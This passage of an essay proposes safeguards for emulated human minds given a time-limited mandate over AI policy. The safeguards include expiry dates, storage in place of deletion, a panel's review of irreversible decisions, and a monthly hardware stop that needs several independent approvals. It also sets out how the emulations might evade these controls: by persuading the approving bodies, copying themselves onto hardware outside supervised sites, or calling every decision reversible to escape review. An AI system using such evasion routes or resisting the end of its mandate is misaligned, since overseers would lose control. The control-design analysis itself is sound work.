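Whichever design a project chose, it could set a date when the emulations' power would end unless the public renewed it. The project could then store the emulations instead of killing them. The memo's figures imply that storing one would cost about $70,000 a month, compared with $29 million a month to run it. A panel would find it easier to dismiss someone it could restart later. Storing a person indefinitely would still be harsh, so the project could promise each former member an hour of running time a day. At five times human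 speed, each would experience five hours a day, at a cost of about $15 million a year per person.

The project would also have to decide what happens to the emulations' orders when their mandate ends. If every restriction on AI ended too, a laboratory that disliked them would have a reason to obstruct the mandate's renewal. The restrictions could instead stay in force for another six months while a new group took over. Emergency powers would need a much shorter limit.

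During the mandate, the living panel could require more approval for decisions that are harder to undo. The emulations might pause an AI training run on their own authority, because someone could restart it the next day. Decisions that would take years to reverse would need the panel's approval. Anything permanent would require a long delay and a wider public vote. The panel would have to classify the decisions itself, because emulations that wanted more freedom could call everything reversible.

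Even this could fail gradually. A government might let emulations manage its electricity grid under a contract it could cancel at any time. After ten years, the engineers who knew how to run the grid would have retired, so cancelling would cause blackouts. Other countries might have done the same. One precaution would be to switch the emulations off for a week every year and see what stopped working.

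A more basic objection is that people with power may refuse to give it up after their mandate expires. Roman dictators took office for up to six months, and for centuries most stepped down on time. But Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, became dictator for life. An expiry date works best when the officeholder lacks the means to ignore it.

Early emulations would have very little ability to ignore it. Each would need at least 10,000 chips and more than a thousand terabytes of memory, so it could not easily hide or move itself. Operators could design the hardware to stop every month unless three of five independent bodies approved its continued use. If each body independently had a 10% chance of being influenced by the emulations, the chance that at least three would be is less than 1%. The real risk would be higher if the same persuasive emulations were talking to all five. Requiring three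 approvals would also make it harder for any one government to coerce the emulations by threatening to switch them off.

This protection would weaken as emulations needed less hardware. If one could run on 20 chips instead of 20,000, a copy could fit in an ordinary company's server room and keep running after operators switched off the official data centre. The mandate should therefore also end early if tests show that an emulation could run on hardware outside the supervised sites. The panel would have to commission those tests from living engineers, because the emulations would have an interest in the result.
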